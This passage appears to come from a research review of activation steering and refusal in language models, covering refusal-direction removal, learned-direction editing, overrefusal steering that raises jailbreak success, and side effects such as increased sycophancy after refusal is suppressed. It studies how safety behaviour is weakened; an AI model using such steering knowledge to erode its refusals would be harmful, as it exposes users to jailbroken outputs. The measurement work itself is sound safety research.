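A direction can predict nearly all of an effect while causing only a small part of it. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are $x_1 + 4x_2$ and the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ change the log-odds by 5 and −5, and the sign of each vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicts whether it raises or lowers them. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which still change the log-odds by 4 and −4. The effect falls by only 20% because most of it came from the second coordinate, which varied with the first.

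Li and colleagues offer two such explanations: other directions may also contribute to refusal, as in Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, or later layers may recreate the refusal component from what remains. Measurement noise could also make the reduction look smaller than it was, because noise keeps an average of absolute changes above zero even when the true change is zero.

### Learning what to remove

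Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to remove instead of using the refusal direction. They adjust a direction $\hat r$ of length 1 to solve

$$\min_{\hat r}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{false refusal}} \le \varepsilon_f,$$

and then steer with $v^* = v - (\hat r^\top v)\,\hat r$. The first term penalises any loss of refusal on harmful prompts. The constraints limit how far the edited vector can depart from the original's intended effect and how much it can increase refusals of harmless prompts.

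The table gives average attack success rates for three steered behaviours (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) across plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

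The improvement carried over to three kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci had not used in training. The edited vectors' intended effect averaged between 88% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 113% (Llama-3.1-8B) of the original vectors' effect. The false refusal rate hardly changed on ordinary instructions, but on XSTest it was up to 4.2 percentage points higher than with the original vectors.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the original vector contains a harmful component separable from the useful part. Their results show that a vector can have the intended effect without making the model less safe. They are weaker evidence about what the original vector contained, because the edit can add a new push as well as remove an old one. If $v = (1, 0)$ and $\hat r = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the edited vector is $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, whose second coordinate is no longer zero. If lowering that coordinate makes the model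 refuse, the edit has added a push towards refusal. That would explain why both Qwen models became harder to attack than they were without steering.

Results with the edited vectors are also hard to reconcile with a flat boundary. Adding them at half strength lowered Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on one jailbreak by 13.1 points, but subtracting them at half strength also lowered it, by 10.0 points. If the boundary were flat, a vector that makes a model refuse more when added would have to make it refuse less when subtracted. Li and Kasneci had trained at small strengths because they expected the response to be roughly linear there, but this result suggests that it was already nonlinear.

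Separating the two parts was also sensitive to the method's settings. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the limit on false refusals raised false refusals by 13.2 percentage points over the unsteered model, and dropping both limits raised them by 50.4 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, letting the method remove two directions instead of one lowered attack success a little further but more than halved the intended effect.

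### Steering against overrefusal

A vector meant to reduce overrefusal should leave refusals of harmful requests unchanged. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tests for three kinds of specificity. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity means preserving refusals of plainly harmful requests, and robust specificity means preserving safety under jailbreaks. The study compared five steering methods in four models, and gave the methods examples of harmful requests that the models should still refuse.

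The table shows results before and after steering with difference-in-means vectors. The first column of results is the share of hard but harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model answered. The other two show the share of replies to harmful requests that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Safe replies, plain requests | Safe replies, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
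| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 58% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% → 86% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 95% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35% → 54% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering made all four models answer more harmless prompts and mostly preserved safe replies to plain harmful requests, but it also made all four easier to jailbreak. The other methods followed a similar pattern. The smallest drops in jailbreak resistance mostly came from methods that improved helpfulness less, or from one that first removes the overlap between the overrefusal direction and the direction for justified refusals.

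The result for plain requests is also less reassuring than it looks. The researchers chose each steering strength, without using jailbreaks, to make the model answer as many harmless prompts and as few harmful ones as possible on a validation set. The harmful prompts for training and testing came from the same benchmark.

In plots of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. The study takes this as a sign that steering cannot cleanly separate jailbroken requests from harmless ones. However, a vector that shifts every request by the same amount relative to a flat boundary would also produce the results in the table. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 6 for a plain harmful request and 1 for both an overrefused request and a jailbroken one. Lowering all three by 2 leaves the plain harmful request at 4, so the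 model still refuses it, but the other two fall to −1, so the model answers both. Any vector that lowers all three equally and is strong enough to fix the overrefusal will also make the model answer the jailbroken request. Plain harmful requests are therefore as weak a test of steering as AdvBench was of ProSafePrune.

### Effects on other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects on a wider range of behaviours. Their benchmark has 18 datasets covering nine areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning, social behaviour and moral judgement. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to suppress refusal or to reduce hallucination or bias, and then tested each model on everything else. If $\Delta_d$ is the change in a model's score on dataset $d$, and $P$ is the set of datasets outside the steered area, then

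$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P} \Delta_d^2}.$$

Squaring the changes stops gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another. It also means random variation between runs raises the score, so small scores may not reflect real side effects.

Social behaviour changed most, with some scores falling by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal made the models more sycophantic and more likely to try to prolong conversations. Scoring could explain some of this, because a refusal counts as not showing the unwanted behaviour, so a model that no longer refuses has more chances to show it. Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2%.

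The effects also differed between models. Suppressing refusal made Llama-3.1-8B much worse at judging everyday moral dilemmas but hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Llama, steering against one kind of hallucination also weakened refusal, leaving the model partly jailbroken.

Two safeguards helped. The first discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token predictions too much on ordinary Alpaca instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The second, CAST-style conditional steering, reduced side effects when steering against refusal. It worked less well for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used for calibration, so the method steered the model when it should not have.

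Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, since it makes the directions of different features overlap, but they did not test this. They also did not measure the side effects of making models refuse more, because adding the refusal vector is known to make models refuse everything. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about steering models from compliance to refusal, which researchers do to measure distance to the boundary.

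### Carrying a boundary over to new prompts

A crossing strength measured on one set of prompts may not apply to another. The crossing strength for the average prompt is $-a/s$, where $a$ is the average log-odds of refusal without steering and $s$ is the change in log-odds per unit of strength. In the overrefusal example, $s = -2$, and the model switches from refusing to answering at a strength of 3 for a plain harmful request but 0.5 for a jailbroken one. A researcher who tested only plain requests would overestimate the safe range by a factor of six, even though the same flat boundary applies to both kinds of request.

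A change in $s$ would be more serious. If $s$ were −1 for jailbroken requests, they would cross the boundary at 1 instead of 0.5. A flat boundary cannot produce different slopes for the same vector, so correcting for the prompts' starting positions would not be enough. Tan and colleagues found that slopes can differ greatly between prompts, and even change sign, at least in multiple-choice tests. Researchers should therefore report $a$ and $s$ separately for each set of prompts, including jailbreaks, harmless requests that look risky and prompts in other languages. RASS was much less successful at selecting overrefused prompts in other languages than in English.

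Vectors for unrelated traits can also test whether the boundary is flat. If it is, each vector should change the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every set of prompts, provided the log-odds are estimated from repeated replies to each prompt and not from the share of prompts refused. A vector that makes the model refuse more on one set and less on another would show that the boundary has a different orientation in the two regions. Li and colleagues' experiments already combine many vectors with plain and jailbroken requests, so repeating them with this measure would be a good first step.
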